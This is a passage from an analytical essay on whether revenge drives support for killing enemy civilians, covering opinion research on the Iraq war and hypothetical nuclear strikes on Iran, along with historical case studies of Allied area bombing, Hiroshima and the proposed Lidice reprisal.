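People can defend torturing a bomber by saying that he brought it on himself. That argument is much weaker in war, because most of the people killed when an air force bombs a city took no part in any attack. If angry or punitive people are still more willing to support the bombing, the victims' liability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Researchers have studied American opinion on two such cases, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and a hypothetical nuclear strike on Iran. The Iran surveys also included an option that the interrogation studies left out, a second method that does far more harm for no extra benefit.

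### Iraq and the wish to avenge September 11

President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by alleging that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction and had ties to al-Qaeda, and by warning that waiting for final proof could mean waiting for a mushroom cloud. In the lesser-evil formula, he was claiming a worrying q and an enormous B. Revenge for the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which Iraq had played no part, is not part of this argument.

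Many Americans nevertheless believed that Iraq was involved in the September 11 attacks. *Revenge in US Public Support for War Against Iraq* (Liberman and Skitka, 2017) combined two surveys of overlapping samples from the same online panel, one about revenge and the other about Iraq's supposed role. People who wrongly blamed Iraq were more likely to say that a war would satisfy their desire for revenge. Those who said so were more likely to support the war, even after the researchers controlled for political views and for the war's perceived costs and security benefits. These people were wrong about Iraq, but they at least directed their anger at the country they thought responsible.

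A substantial proportion of those who said Iraq was not involved also expected the war to satisfy a desire for revenge, and this too increased support for it. Liberman's *After 9/11, America was Out Looking for a Fight*, written for The National Interest twenty years after the attacks, reports that most people who saw "no connection at all" between Iraq and the attacks said that invading would to some degree satisfy their moral outrage, their need for vengeance and their "desire to hurt those responsible". The last answer is puzzling, since by their own account those responsible were not in Iraq. "To some degree" includes even slight satisfaction, and some respondents may have agreed with whatever the survey put to them, but a wish for security alone would not explain the answer.

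Liberman and Skitka (2018) argue in *Vicarious Retribution in U.S. Public Support for War against Iraq* that Americans redirected their anger over the September 11 attacks at Iraq partly because it is an Arab and Muslim state. People who were angrier about the attacks were more belligerent towards Iraq, especially if they saw Arabs and Muslims as all alike. Their desire for revenge also lasted longer. This anger was incidental for anyone who knew that Iraq was not involved in the attacks.

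The timing also suggests that anger mattered. Since 1991, about half of Americans had told Gallup that they would support sending troops to remove Saddam. By November 2001 the figure was above 70 per cent, although Bush had not yet begun to emphasise the Iraqi threat. Some of this rise could have been an honest change of mind, because a hostile dictator may look more dangerous after an attack by nineteen hijackers. Many Americans were also willing to attack Iraq before September 11. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs cites Gallup polls from February 1998 in which seven in ten said they would support an attack, though that could mean a few air strikes, so the question may not be comparable with one about sending troops to overthrow a government.

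Liberman reports that anger was strongly related to support for war after the attacks. With anger held constant, more frightened people were either less supportive of war or no more supportive than others, which suggests that the attacks did not increase support mainly by frightening people. Anger was also more common than fear and lasted longer. In a survey by Skitka, 70 per cent of people felt much or very much outrage immediately after the attacks, and 41 per cent felt that much fear. By January 2002, about half still felt that much outrage, but only 15 per cent felt that much fear.

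Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005), in *Threat Anxiety and Support of Anti Terrorism Policies*, likewise found that the most anxious Americans were less supportive of military action against terrorists. They distinguish anxiety, which makes people avoid risks, from the belief that a threat is serious, which increases the desire to retaliate. Beliefs about danger did matter, but it is harder to tell whether they made people want to retaliate or whether people who wanted to retaliate came to see more danger.

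Surveys that follow people over time help a little in separating cause from effect. Liberman's list of publications describes a 2018 conference paper which found that people who were angry and wanted revenge soon after September 11 were stronger supporters of war with Iraq over a year later. This held regardless of their beliefs about Iraq's involvement, the terrorist threat or the risks of war. Their anger came before the campaign for the war, so the campaign probably didn't cause it.

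Experiments provide some further support. In one presented by Liberman in 2013, hypothetical Taliban attacks on American soil raised support for the war in Afghanistan more than the threat of attacks did. Anger and revenge statistically accounted for the difference, while fear and perceived threat did not. In *Motivated and Displaced Revenge*, researchers reminded some Americans of September 11 before asking about military intervention in Syria. A desire to avenge the attacks weakened opposition to intervention, but only among liberals and moderates.

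*Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence* describes experiments in Israel that separated the wish for justice from the belief that violence would be useful. Reminding participants of their own mortality strengthened their wish for justice, but only when they were responding to a severe attack. It had no significant effect on their belief that violence would be useful. This is a counterexample to the idea that people who want to punish always come to believe that punishment will work.

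A general inclination to punish also predicts support for war. In *An Eye for an Eye* (2006), Liberman found that supporters of the death penalty were more hawkish than its opponents about the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq. He later found the same pattern among opinion leaders in 1991, and those who supported the death penalty were also more likely to condone the Iraqi death toll. Iraq had invaded Kuwait, not the United States, so this looks more like retribution than revenge.

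### A nuclear strike on Iran

The Iraq surveys depend heavily on people admitting that they want revenge. Surveys about a nuclear strike on Iran depend on this less, because researchers can change the numbers in the scenario and see how people's choices change.

In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave participants a story modelled on President Truman's choice in 1945. Iran sinks an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 sailors, and the United States invades. The United States will eventually win, but another 20,000 American soldiers will die. The president could instead drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrendering. Some participants read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, others two million. According to Scientific American, about 56 per cent approved of the strike at the lower death toll and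 48 per cent at the higher one. About 59 per cent would have supported a president's decision to strike at either death toll.

In *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020) repeated the survey with 444 Americans. Support for the strike was lower this time, and the death toll affected it even less. Of those who read that 100,000 civilians would die, 34.5 per cent approved of the strike, compared with 33.9 per cent of those who read that two million would. Supporters of the death penalty were more likely to approve. So were supporters of gun rights, abortion restrictions and immigration raids, which have no obvious bearing on how to end a war with Iran.

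The survey also asked how close people felt to Iranians, using pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Among those who chose two separate circles, 47 per cent approved of the strike. Among those who chose the two pairs with the most overlap, only 7 and 12 per cent did. People who rated Iranians as less than fully evolved were also considerably more likely to approve. Bastian and colleagues had found a similar connection between dehumanizing criminals and punishing them, but here the victims were civilians. These are correlations, so they don't show whether thinking less of Iranians leads people to want to bomb them or the reverse.

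People may still distinguish guilty from innocent victims when someone points out the difference. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, participants judged whether a pilot should fire on a building containing an Islamic State operative and a bystander. They found firing much more acceptable if the bystander was guilty, and the bystander's guilt accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in their answers. Compared with other participants, those who scored high on a scale of belief in total war thought guilty bystanders, but not innocent ones, more deserving of death.

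Participants approved of killing two million civilians as readily as 100,000, but each participant saw only one of these numbers. Both are too large to imagine, and someone who reads only "100,000" has nothing to compare it with. Slovic and colleagues call this psychic numbing. Equal approval therefore doesn't show that people want revenge and don't care how many die. To find out whether anyone wants the extra deaths, researchers have to show the same person both numbers.

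### Choosing the deadlier bomb

For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues surveyed 2,957 Americans online in September and October 2024. This was before the real war between the United States and Iran, which began at the end of February 2026 according to Salon's *Trump's politics of death extend far beyond Iran* (2026). Participants first chose between continuing the ground war and a single nuclear strike, which would kill either 100,000 or two million civilians. They then read that the military had identified two possible targets in the city, one for each death toll, and chose again from all three options.

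In the story, either bomb would shorten the war and spare American soldiers. If the two are equally effective, the larger one is a dominated option, because it kills 1.9 million more people without saving any more soldiers. Even someone who cares very little about Iranian lives should choose the smaller one if the only purpose is to save soldiers. Someone who prefers the larger bomb must have another reason, possibly a wish for more Iranians to die.

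In twelve of the fourteen groups, only 112 of 2,453 participants, or about 5 per cent, preferred the larger bomb when they could choose either. The researchers used the other two groups to test a different question. Of the 338 people who had supported killing two million when that was the only strike on offer, 259 switched to the smaller bomb. Most of them had evidently been willing to accept the extra deaths without wanting them.

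The supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* gives the earlier choices of the 112. Fifty-six had chosen the larger bomb at first and stayed with it, perhaps partly because people like to be consistent. But another 45 had first chosen the smaller bomb and switched to the larger one when it became available, which consistency can't explain. Carelessness is not a good explanation either. In the groups that first saw the smaller bomb, 11.6 per cent of those who had chosen it switched to the larger one, compared with 0.5 per cent of those who had chosen the ground war. If people were clicking at random, these figures would probably be closer.

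Participants also explained their final choice in writing, and a computer analysis sorted 2,422 of these answers into ten groups by main theme. Payback was the main theme for one group of 198 people, 26.8 per cent of whom chose the larger bomb. In the other groups, the share ranged from 0 to 15 per cent, but the group at 15 per cent contained only 20 people. The next highest share was 10.2 per cent, among 332 people who wrote mainly that American lives were worth more. The payback group made up only 8 per cent of the sample but included 53 of the 112 people who chose the larger bomb.

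Some who preferred the larger bomb denied that its victims were innocent. One wrote, "There are no civilians in a land that is a proxy terrorist state." Someone who believes this no longer needs a lesser-evil argument, because on this view everyone in the city is liable or deserves to die.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a desire for payback can motivate a choice that other people defend as a way of saving lives. But most people who wrote about payback did not choose the larger bomb. Fifty-five per cent chose the smaller one and 18 per cent chose the ground war. People also wrote their explanations after choosing, so some may have used angry language to justify a choice they had made for another reason.

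Participants who mentioned payback often mentioned deterrence too, saying for instance that other countries would learn not to provoke the United States. For someone who wants to frighten future enemies, the larger bomb may work better, so it is not strictly dominated. It would still be very hard to justify, because with k at 1, the additional deterrence would have to save more than 1.9 million lives. Some participants may also have thought that a bigger shock was more likely to make Iran surrender, since they were not explicitly told that the two bombs would work equally well.

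The reasons people rated as important do not establish why some moved from the smaller to the larger bomb. All 41 who moved and rated the goal of reducing American deaths considered it important, but so did 96 per cent of those who stayed with the smaller bomb. This goal therefore can't explain the difference between the groups. They differed more in how they regarded the victims. The difficulty of comprehending so many civilian deaths carried weight with 49 per cent of those who moved, compared with 66 per cent of those who stayed. Nobody could choose punishing Iran as a reason because it was not among the seven considerations listed.

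### Saving American soldiers

Most support for a nuclear strike depended on how many Americans it would save. The researchers varied the number of soldiers who would die in the ground war from 100 to 40,000, and in one version did not mention future deaths. Support for the smaller bomb was 14 per cent in that version, 21 per cent at 100 deaths and 50 per cent at 40,000. Support for the larger bomb rose from 15 to 36 per cent. If people had wanted only to avenge the aircraft carrier, the number of soldiers still at risk should have made no difference.

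Even so, these choices are hard to defend as lesser evils. To justify killing 100,000 civilians to save 100 soldiers, k would have to be below 0.001, which means valuing one American soldier above a thousand Iranian civilians. Even at 40,000 soldiers, k would have to be below 0.4. Some participants reasonably pointed out that a ground war kills civilians too, and the story gave no figure for those deaths. Someone who expected a very bloody invasion could think that the smaller bomb would save lives overall.

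Women were more likely than men to support a strike whenever the story gave a number of American deaths, though the women's preference was more often slight. When the story gave no number, men were more supportive. Women and men scored almost the same on the survey's measure of punitiveness, so a greater wish to punish is unlikely to explain the women's choices. A wish to protect the soldiers is a better explanation.

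That measure gave one point for each of eight views, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who held at least five were almost five times as likely to support a strike as people who held none or one. But when the story did not mention future American deaths, fewer than 20 per cent of even the most punitive participants supported either strike.

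This seems to count against payback as an explanation, but the supplement's figures complicate this. The table combines support for the two bombs at participants' first choice.

| Punitive views held | Future American deaths not mentioned | 100 deaths | 40,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| 2 to 4 | 17% | 17% | 46% |
| 5 to 8 | 19% | 42% | 58% |

Mentioning 100 deaths made almost no difference to the first two groups but more than doubled support among the most punitive people. The lives of 100 soldiers are a very small benefit compared with those of at least 100,000 civilians. Mentioning the deaths may have given people who already wanted to punish Iran an acceptable reason to do so, much as a cheaper prison gave Fincher and Tetlock's participants an acceptable reason to choose the violent one. Liberman similarly found in a 2014 study that retributive Americans favoured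 more forceful responses to international aggression only when the researchers mentioned casualties.

The other explanation is that the most punitive people cared more about American soldiers. It is hard to tell from the survey which explanation is right. The version without future deaths was also run about a month after the others and described political opposition to the war instead, so the difference might not be due to the deaths alone.

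The measure is another problem. Its other six items concern belief in Hell, the need for a mighty leader, Confederate monuments, abortion, guns and the southern border. Many of these have more to do with party, religion or authoritarianism than with punishment. Among Republicans, 68 per cent scored high, compared with 8 per cent of Democrats. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues point out that Republicans and Democrats with similar scores supported the strikes at similar rates, and conclude that the party difference is mostly psychological. But people who agree about guns, abortion and the border already have similar politics, so comparing them also removes much of the political difference.

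The answers to individual items don't point clearly to retribution either. Among people who first chose the smaller bomb, those who switched to the larger one were more likely than those who didn't to say that some people deserve to suffer (47 against 31 per cent). The two groups differed more on whether the country needs a mighty leader to destroy sinfulness (84 against 59 per cent), and only slightly on the death penalty (76 against 70 per cent). Only 45 people switched, so these figures are imprecise. They suggest that a taste for overwhelming force, or for leaders who use it, may matter as much as a belief that some people deserve to suffer.

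### The smaller bomb as a lesser evil

The same survey shows that people can come to see a terrible act as the lesser evil for reasons unrelated to revenge. Adding a second bomb to the options had very different effects depending on which one participants had seen first:

| | Saw the 100,000-death strike first | Saw the two-million-death strike first |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: the strike on offer | 31.6% | 27.6% |
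| Second choice: 100,000-death strike | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Second choice: two-million-death strike | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Second choice: either strike | 32.2% | 40.0% |

Among those who first saw only the larger bomb, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40.0 per cent once the smaller one was available. Most of the increase came from 169 people who had preferred the ground war to killing two million civilians but now preferred killing 100,000. Some people called the smaller bomb the lesser evil, and one described it as "kind of like a bargain".

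Part of this increase is unsurprising, since a person can consistently reject a strike that kills two million people and accept one that kills 100,000. The groups that saw the smaller bomb first give an idea of how many people hold that view. They ended up with the same three options, and 32.2 per cent chose a nuclear strike. The remaining gap of about eight percentage points seems to be due to the order in which people saw the bombs. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large between two sets of more than 1,200 people.

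One group had just considered two million deaths, which made 100,000 look moderate. Anger at Iran is not a plausible explanation for this gap, because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random and both groups read about the same sunken aircraft carrier, so they should have been about equally angry on average. The mistake is to treat the less harmful of two bombings as the least harmful option available. The ground war was still an option, and the smaller bomb was no better an alternative to it than before.

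Punitive people were more likely to make this mistake. Among participants who had first preferred the ground war to the larger bomb, about 27 per cent of the most punitive switched to the smaller bomb, compared with about 10 per cent of the least punitive. A wish to punish may therefore make the comparison more tempting, but people who show little sign of that wish can also make the mistake.

After their final choice, participants rated how important it was to them that killing 100,000 people was "somehow better" than killing two million. Those who called this important were on average 46 percentage points more likely to have chosen the smaller bomb. That figure probably exaggerates the effect of the comparison, because someone who has just chosen to kill 100,000 people has a motive to say that it could have been worse. The smaller difference between the randomly assigned groups is much better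 evidence of that effect.

People were also more willing to use the bomb when it would cut expected American deaths from 8,000 to zero than when it would cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although either strike would save 8,000 soldiers. Prospect theory, a standard account of how people judge gains and losses, predicts this. The preference is another example of a bias in counting lives that has no obvious connection to hating the enemy.

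Seeing both bombs together made some people less willing to use either. Thirty-six people who had first chosen the smaller bomb and 23 who had first chosen the larger one switched to the ground war. Several said they had thought again about the civilians, who, unlike the soldiers, had never agreed to take part in a war.

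## Leaders' decisions: city bombing, Hiroshima and reprisals

Wartime leaders' bombing decisions kill people, whereas survey respondents who choose the larger bomb do so only hypothetically. Leaders also have better information, advisers who disagree with them and concerns about how historians will judge them. Because they leave minutes, letters and diaries, researchers can sometimes compare what they said in public, what they told their colleagues and what they did.

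### What would count as evidence

Leaders normally have mixed motives. A prime minister can want both to shorten a war and to make the enemy suffer, and the same air raid may satisfy both wishes. The question is whether he would have ordered it without the grievance. A vengeful remark can't settle this, because leaders also talk about revenge to encourage people who have been bombed or to silence a critic, and an angry leader may still decide on other grounds. A calm memorandum is inconclusive too, since a leader who wants revenge has good reason to hide it.

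It is more useful to look at how leaders treated their own forecasts. If a leader kept a policy after advisers showed that the forecast behind it was badly wrong, the forecast was probably not the reason for the policy. Similar doubt arises if nobody examined a less harmful alternative, or if the policy continued after the need for it had passed.

But all of this can have causes other than revenge. Officials defend bad forecasts out of stubbornness or to protect a budget, and large organisations are slow to stop what they are doing. So this evidence may show that the stated reason was not the real one, but not that the real one was revenge. To establish revenge, it helps to know whether the leader gave less weight to the enemy's civilians than to other civilians in the same danger.

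### The forecast behind area bombing

In July 1940, after Germany had overrun France, Churchill wrote to a colleague that he could see only one way to win, an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers" (quoted in Gilbert, 2005, *Churchill and Bombing Policy*). The language is ferocious, but Churchill argued that the attack was necessary because Britain had no ally on the Continent capable of defeating the German army.

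Churchill also spoke of payback. In May 1940 he told the War Cabinet that Germany had given "ample justification for retaliation", and in 1943 he called it "poetic justice" that the Germans were losing the war in the air. A month later, he watched a film of the bombed city of Wuppertal and asked, "Are we beasts? Are we taking this too far?" A writer could make Churchill look either vengeful or troubled by choosing among Gilbert's quotations.

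The policy known as area bombing, which targeted whole built-up districts, began with a directive of 14 February 1942. Six weeks later Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell (formerly Frederick Lindemann), wrote a memorandum in support of it, arguing that the best way to break German morale was to destroy people's homes. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A bomber drops about 40 tons of bombs in its lifetime.
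2. Each ton that lands on a built-up area makes 100 to 200 people homeless.
3. Britain will have about 10,000 more bombers by the middle of 1943.
4. If half of their bombs land on built-up areas, that is 200,000 tons, which is enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless.
5. Germany's 58 largest towns have 22 million inhabitants, so most of them will lose their homes, and this will break the spirit of the people.

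The air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, found the calculation "simple, clear and convincing", according to the archive's summary of his minute to Churchill (6 April 1942). He noted, however, that bomber production would first have to meet certain conditions.

Sir Henry Tizard, another government scientist, disagreed with Cherwell's estimate. He expected 7,000 bombers rather than 10,000, and thought that no more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target. Those two changes alone reduce the 200,000 tons to 70,000 and the number of homeless people to between 7 and 14 million. The physicist Patrick Blackett independently concluded that the estimate was six times too high. Wilkie reports in *Massacre by miscalculation* that a postwar survey found it was ten times too high.

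Neither man's figures covered the last step, that losing their homes would break people's spirits, which was at least as doubtful. Cherwell relied on research into the bombing of Hull and Birmingham, but when the researchers published their findings in April 1942, they reported anxiety and no mass anti-social behaviour. Churchill had said in a 1941 speech that Londoners would unanimously reject a truce in the bombing of cities if asked to vote on one. British leaders were proud that bombing had not broken their own people, yet expected it to break the Germans. Cherwell's answer was that Germany would suffer about ten times as much damage as Hull.

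Leaders appear to have kept this forecast after considering a serious challenge to it. Cherwell replied that the bombing would be catastrophic for Germany even on Tizard's figures, according to the archive's summary of his letter to Tizard (22 April 1942). The government asked a High Court judge to review the dispute, and he doubted that Germany could stand 12 or 18 months of intensified bombing if the Russians held out on land, but Germany fought on for three years. Tizard's objection was also narrower than his later reputation suggests. In his letter to Sinclair (20 April 1942), he accepted the policy in principle but argued that it could succeed only on a much larger scale.

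Ministers also considered alternatives. Tizard argued that a much smaller bombing force could tie up just as many German guns and fighters. In June 1942, the War Cabinet discussed whether bombers would be more useful hunting submarines, and Sinclair said that he had already moved four squadrons to that work. Norman Brook, the deputy cabinet secretary, recorded this discussion in the War Cabinet notes (1942).

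Churchill seems not to have relied on Cherwell's forecast. Two weeks before the memorandum, he had written to Sinclair that bombing would not decide the war, but that it was better than doing nothing and was "a formidable method of injuring the enemy". The last phrase could express a wish to hurt Germans for its own sake or an ordinary military aim. Churchill also had to answer Stalin, who was demanding an invasion of France that Britain and the United States could not yet mount, and bombing was what they could offer him instead. Sinclair and the head of the air force, Sir Charles Portal, needed an argument to protect their bombers from rival claims by the army and navy. So Cherwell's figures were probably not the actual reason for the policy, but alliance politics and rivalry between the services could explain it without revenge.

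### After the emergency had passed

The philosopher Michael Walzer gives the best-known defence of the early bombing in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argues that a government may deliberately attack civilians only in a "supreme emergency", when a danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. He thinks a Nazi victory was such a danger, and that in 1940 Britain had no other means of preventing it. But the emergency was over once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Germany was no longer winning. Most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that, and Walzer thinks their deaths had no such justification.

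One can accept Walzer's principle but dispute his dates. The Soviet Union might have collapsed in 1942, and its survival was less obvious then than it is now. Besides attacking morale, bombing also diverted German resources. According to Gilbert, it was keeping half of Germany's fighter strength away from the Eastern Front by June 1942, and the 1943 raids on the Ruhr forced Germany to assign 100,000 men to repairs. But these are ordinary military benefits, so bombing for their sake has to pass the ordinary lesser-evil test against other uses of the bombers.

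Leaders justified the bombing in 1940 as the only way to win, in 1942 as a substitute for a second front, in 1943 as preparation for the landings in France, and in early 1945 as a way to help the Soviet advance. A critic could say that they were finding new reasons to continue a policy they were already committed to, though a defender could correctly reply that the war had changed each time.

By comparison, Churchill tried to limit civilian deaths from the bombing of French railway yards before the Normandy landings. In April 1944, Portal warned that between 20,000 and 40,000 French civilians might die. Churchill told him, "You are piling up an awful load of hatred", and asked General Eisenhower to cap the expected deaths at about a hundred per raid. When Eisenhower refused, Churchill appealed to President Roosevelt, who also refused. Gilbert reports that more than 4,000 French people died,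 and mentions no similar limit for raids on German cities. After the raid on Cologne in May 1942, which killed 486 people, Churchill telegraphed to Roosevelt that there was "plenty more to come".

Churchill evidently gave French civilians more weight than German ones. Anger at Germans could explain this, but he also gave a practical reason. The French were about to receive British and American troops as liberators, and he did not want them to hate those troops. Governments also have obligations to an ally's people that they do not have to an enemy's. The comparison shows that H was smaller in his mind when the victims were German, but not how much of the discount was due to anger.

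### Churchill's minute on terror

British and American bombers destroyed much of Dresden on 13 and 14 February 1945, killing about 25,000 people. On 28 March, Churchill wrote to his military chiefs that it was time to review air raids carried out "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". Finest Hour (2005), a journal about Churchill, prints the full text. Heads of government rarely write that their own side's stated reasons are pretexts.

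Portal objected that the aim had always been to destroy industry and transport, not to terrorise civilians. Churchill withdrew the minute and signed a version drafted by Portal, dated 1 April, which did not use the word "terror". In it he questioned whether area bombing was still in Britain's own interests, because the occupying troops would need somewhere to live. Even the first version had given the shortage of German housing materials as a reason to stop. Neither version expressed sympathy for the people who lived in the houses.

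Portal's account of the aim is hard to believe, and the withdrawn minute was closer to the truth on this point than its replacement. Cherwell had openly proposed breaking the population's spirit, and in August 1942 Churchill had told Stalin that Britain regarded German morale as "a military target" and hoped, if necessary, to shatter almost every dwelling in almost every German city.

Churchill was not a neutral witness, though. The RAF Museum's *On This Day In History* describes how he had pressed Sinclair in late January to consider attacking Berlin and other large cities in eastern Germany. The historian Tami Biddle, interviewed in *Churchill's response to Dresden*, thinks he became nervous afterwards and tried to shift the blame. Terror also differs from revenge. Someone who terrorises civilians to make their government surrender may be doing a grave wrong, but he is aiming at a future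 benefit and has no reason to continue once he can no longer achieve it.

That benefit is harder to find in the case of Dresden. Overy, in *The Post-War Debate*, finds that most detailed histories agree the raid was not necessary to defeat Germany. Robert Saundby, deputy to the head of Bomber Command, Arthur Harris, later denied that the raid was a military necessity. Harris always defended it. He called Dresden "a mass of munitions works" and a key transport centre, and held that attacks on cities were justified if they tended to shorten the war. The British official historians agreed that the bombing was at no stage "wanton". Overy calls the motive ambiguous, because the raid fitted both the long-standing policy of bombing cities and the immediate needs of the armies on the ground.

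The last weeks of the campaign are the clearest case of a policy continuing after the need for it had passed. In early April the Air Staff agreed that further attacks on industrial centres offered no great or immediate advantage. Ten days later, bombers attacked Potsdam, and Churchill asked, "What was the point of going and blowing down Potsdam?" Portal replied that the raid was meant to cut communications west of Berlin and hasten the collapse of German resistance. Momentum seems a better explanation than vengeance, since Churchill, who had said many vengeful things, was the one asking why the bombing continued.

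### Hiroshima

President Truman's words about the atomic bomb are even harder to reconcile. In his public statement of 6 August 1945, he said that the Japanese had begun the war from the air at Pearl Harbor and had been "repaid many fold". Three days later, on the day of the Nagasaki bombing, the church leader Samuel Cavert sent him a telegram asking him to give Japan time to reconsider before he used another bomb. In his reply (Cavert and Truman, 1945, *Messages between Cavert and Truman*), Truman mentioned Pearl Harbor and the murder of American prisoners, then wrote that when dealing with a beast "you have to treat him as a beast".

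This may be the most quoted evidence that revenge drove the decision. But on 9 August, two days before that reply, Truman had written to Senator Richard Russell, who wanted him to hit Japan harder. He said he could not believe Americans should act like beasts because the Japanese did, and that he had "a humane feeling for the women and children in Japan". Truman used the word "beast" in both letters but drew opposite conclusions, each time arguing against the man he was writing to. He wrote both letters after Hiroshima, so they are better evidence of how he defended the decision than of how he made it.

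In an earlier diary entry, *Personal diary, July 25, 1945*, Truman called the bomb "the most terrible bomb in the history of the world" and wrote that he had told his Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, to aim it at soldiers and sailors rather than women and children. Robert Ferrell, who introduced Truman's Potsdam diary in American Heritage, thought the entry showed that Truman was more deeply concerned about the bomb than many historians had believed. The target was a city, so the entry also shows that Truman was deceiving himself or not paying attention.

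Stimson published the standard defence of the atomic bombing in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947. He wrote that he had been told to expect over a million casualties among American forces alone if they invaded Japan, and that Japanese losses would have been much larger. He defended the bombing as a lesser evil, calling it "our least abhorrent choice".

Historians have disputed Stimson's casualty figure. In 1986, Barton Bernstein drew attention to papers from June 1945 in which military planners estimated that an invasion would kill between 25,000 and 46,000 Americans. Stimson's figure included the wounded as well as the dead, but people who repeated the argument often forgot this. Churchill later recalled that he had expected the *loss* of a million American soldiers and half a million British. Defenders of Stimson reply that the planners' estimates were out of date by August, because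 intercepted messages had revealed a large Japanese build-up on Kyushu, where the Americans intended to land.

The disagreement matters less than it seems. The bomb killed perhaps 100,000 people at Hiroshima alone. If the only lives at stake were 46,000 Americans, the decision would fail even with k at 1. It could pass if B also includes the Japanese who would have died in an invasion or a blockade, and the people dying every month in the countries Japan still occupied. A good defence of Hiroshima therefore has to count Asian lives, but when American leaders justified the bombing in public, they gave much more prominence to their own soldiers' lives.

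The lesser-evil argument for the bomb also depends on the alternatives. American officials considered a harmless demonstration, but a panel of scientists advised that it was unlikely to end the war. Stimson recommended telling the Japanese that they could keep their emperor, but Truman left this out of the ultimatum he issued in July. Walzer argues that Japan was not the kind of threat Nazi Germany was, and that the United States should have offered terms before killing civilians to obtain an unconditional surrender. According to the National Security Archive, historians still dispute whether the bomb was necessary to avoid an invasion and whether Truman also wanted to intimidate the Soviet Union. Some believe that the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August did more than the bomb to make Japan surrender. If Truman did want to intimidate the Soviet Union, the official account left out one of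 his actual reasons, which was not revenge.

Truman's conduct after Nagasaki is some evidence that he was not simply seeking revenge. The order of 25 July had authorised the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so the second one needed no new decision. On 10 August, when Japan offered to surrender on one condition, he stopped the atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. On 14 August, still without a formal surrender, he was considering a third bomb, according to a British embassy telegram described in Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599* (2017). He received the surrender notice a few hours later. His willingness to use the bomb seems to have depended on how likely surrender looked, as we would expect if surrender was his aim.

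Anger could still have had a less obvious influence. American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo in March 1945, killing roughly as many people as the bomb did at Hiroshima, so by August no one in Washington had to decide whether to start killing Japanese civilians in very large numbers. Anger about Pearl Harbor and the treatment of prisoners may have made such killing easier to accept. Truman's papers cannot show how he would have weighed the same number of deaths in a country he did not hate.

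### Necessity and provocation together

In a radio address on 9 August, Truman said the United States had used the bomb against people who had attacked without warning and had starved, beaten and executed prisoners. In the next sentence he said it had used the bomb to shorten the war and save thousands of young Americans.

In *Dirty hands, savage enemies, and bad apples*, Elliott, Renic and Wolfendale (2025) sort excuses for war crimes into three families. The first is that a few bad individuals were responsible, the second is that war is hell and nobody can fight it cleanly, and the third is that the crime was a "tragic necessity". The third has two versions. In the "dirty hands" version, a decent person reluctantly does something terrible to save lives, and Walzer's supreme emergency is its most extreme form. In the "savage enemy" version, the enemy's cruelty forces decent people to abandon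 their usual limits. Elliott and colleagues observe that speakers often combine the two. After September 11, for example, the Bush administration described torture as abhorrent to American values but said a barbarous enemy had made it necessary.

Necessity and provocation do not fit together very well as arguments for the bomb. If the bomb was the only way to prevent a much greater loss of life, it would also have been justified against an enemy who had committed no atrocities. What the enemy has done is relevant only as evidence of what he will do next. For example, if the garrison on one island fought to the last man, the garrison on another seems likely to do the same. The execution of prisoners is not evidence of that kind, and the children of Hiroshima had no part in it. A leader who mentions the provocation anyway may be inviting his listeners to give the victims less weight, or he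 may suspect that necessity alone would not persuade them.

But the taxonomy classifies what people say, so it cannot show why they acted. A leader with a good lesser-evil argument would also talk about reluctance and lives saved, and would probably mention any atrocity his country had suffered. Elliott and colleagues start from acts they already regard as crimes, so their categories are more useful for recognising a familiar defence than for deciding whether it is true.

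### The reprisal for Lidice

On 10 June 1942, German forces destroyed the Czech village of Lidice in retaliation for the assassination of Reinhard Heydrich, a senior Nazi official. They killed the men and sent the women to a concentration camp. Three days later, AP's *Czech Minister Wants Bombs to Avenge Village* (1942) reported that Jan Masaryk, a minister in the Czech government in exile, had suggested that Allied airmen exact a ten-to-one penalty.

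Churchill took a more modest version to the War Cabinet on 15 June, after talking to the Czech president, Edvard Beneš. He proposed wiping out three German villages for the one. Brook's notes record a detailed plan in which a hundred bombers would attack at low level in bright moonlight, with incendiaries making up two-thirds of the load, and the government would announce the reason afterwards.

The announcement is the best evidence that Churchill hoped to deter further massacres, since deterrence depends on publicity. He had reasoned the same way in 1914, after German airships bombed Ostend. He wanted to drop at least as many bombs on Aachen and announce that Britain would always respond like this, which he called the only effective way to protect civilians. He promised then to aim at barracks and military property. In 1942, no one mentioned any such targets in the villages he wanted to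 bomb. When his colleagues turned against the idea, he answered that his "instinct" was strongly the other way.

Brook identified most speakers only by their offices, but it is easy to work out who they were. The objections were mostly practical:

| Minister | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Sinclair (Air) | It would divert bombers from military targets, risk their crews and lead to more raids of the same kind |
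| Attlee (Dominions) | He doubted the use of competing with Germans "in frightfulness" |
| Morrison (Home Office) | Germany might attack English villages, which had no shelters, and people would blame the government |
| Bruce (Australia's representative) | It might lead to worse atrocities in Czechoslovakia |
| Anderson (Lord President) | It would cost Britain something and Germany nothing |

Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, seemed to support Churchill, saying that Germans responded only to brute force. Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, was in favour at first and thought there might be some deterrent effect, but changed his mind when he realised how many aircraft it would take. He thought the strongest argument against it was the "waste of a moonlight night". Churchill gave way "unwillingly".

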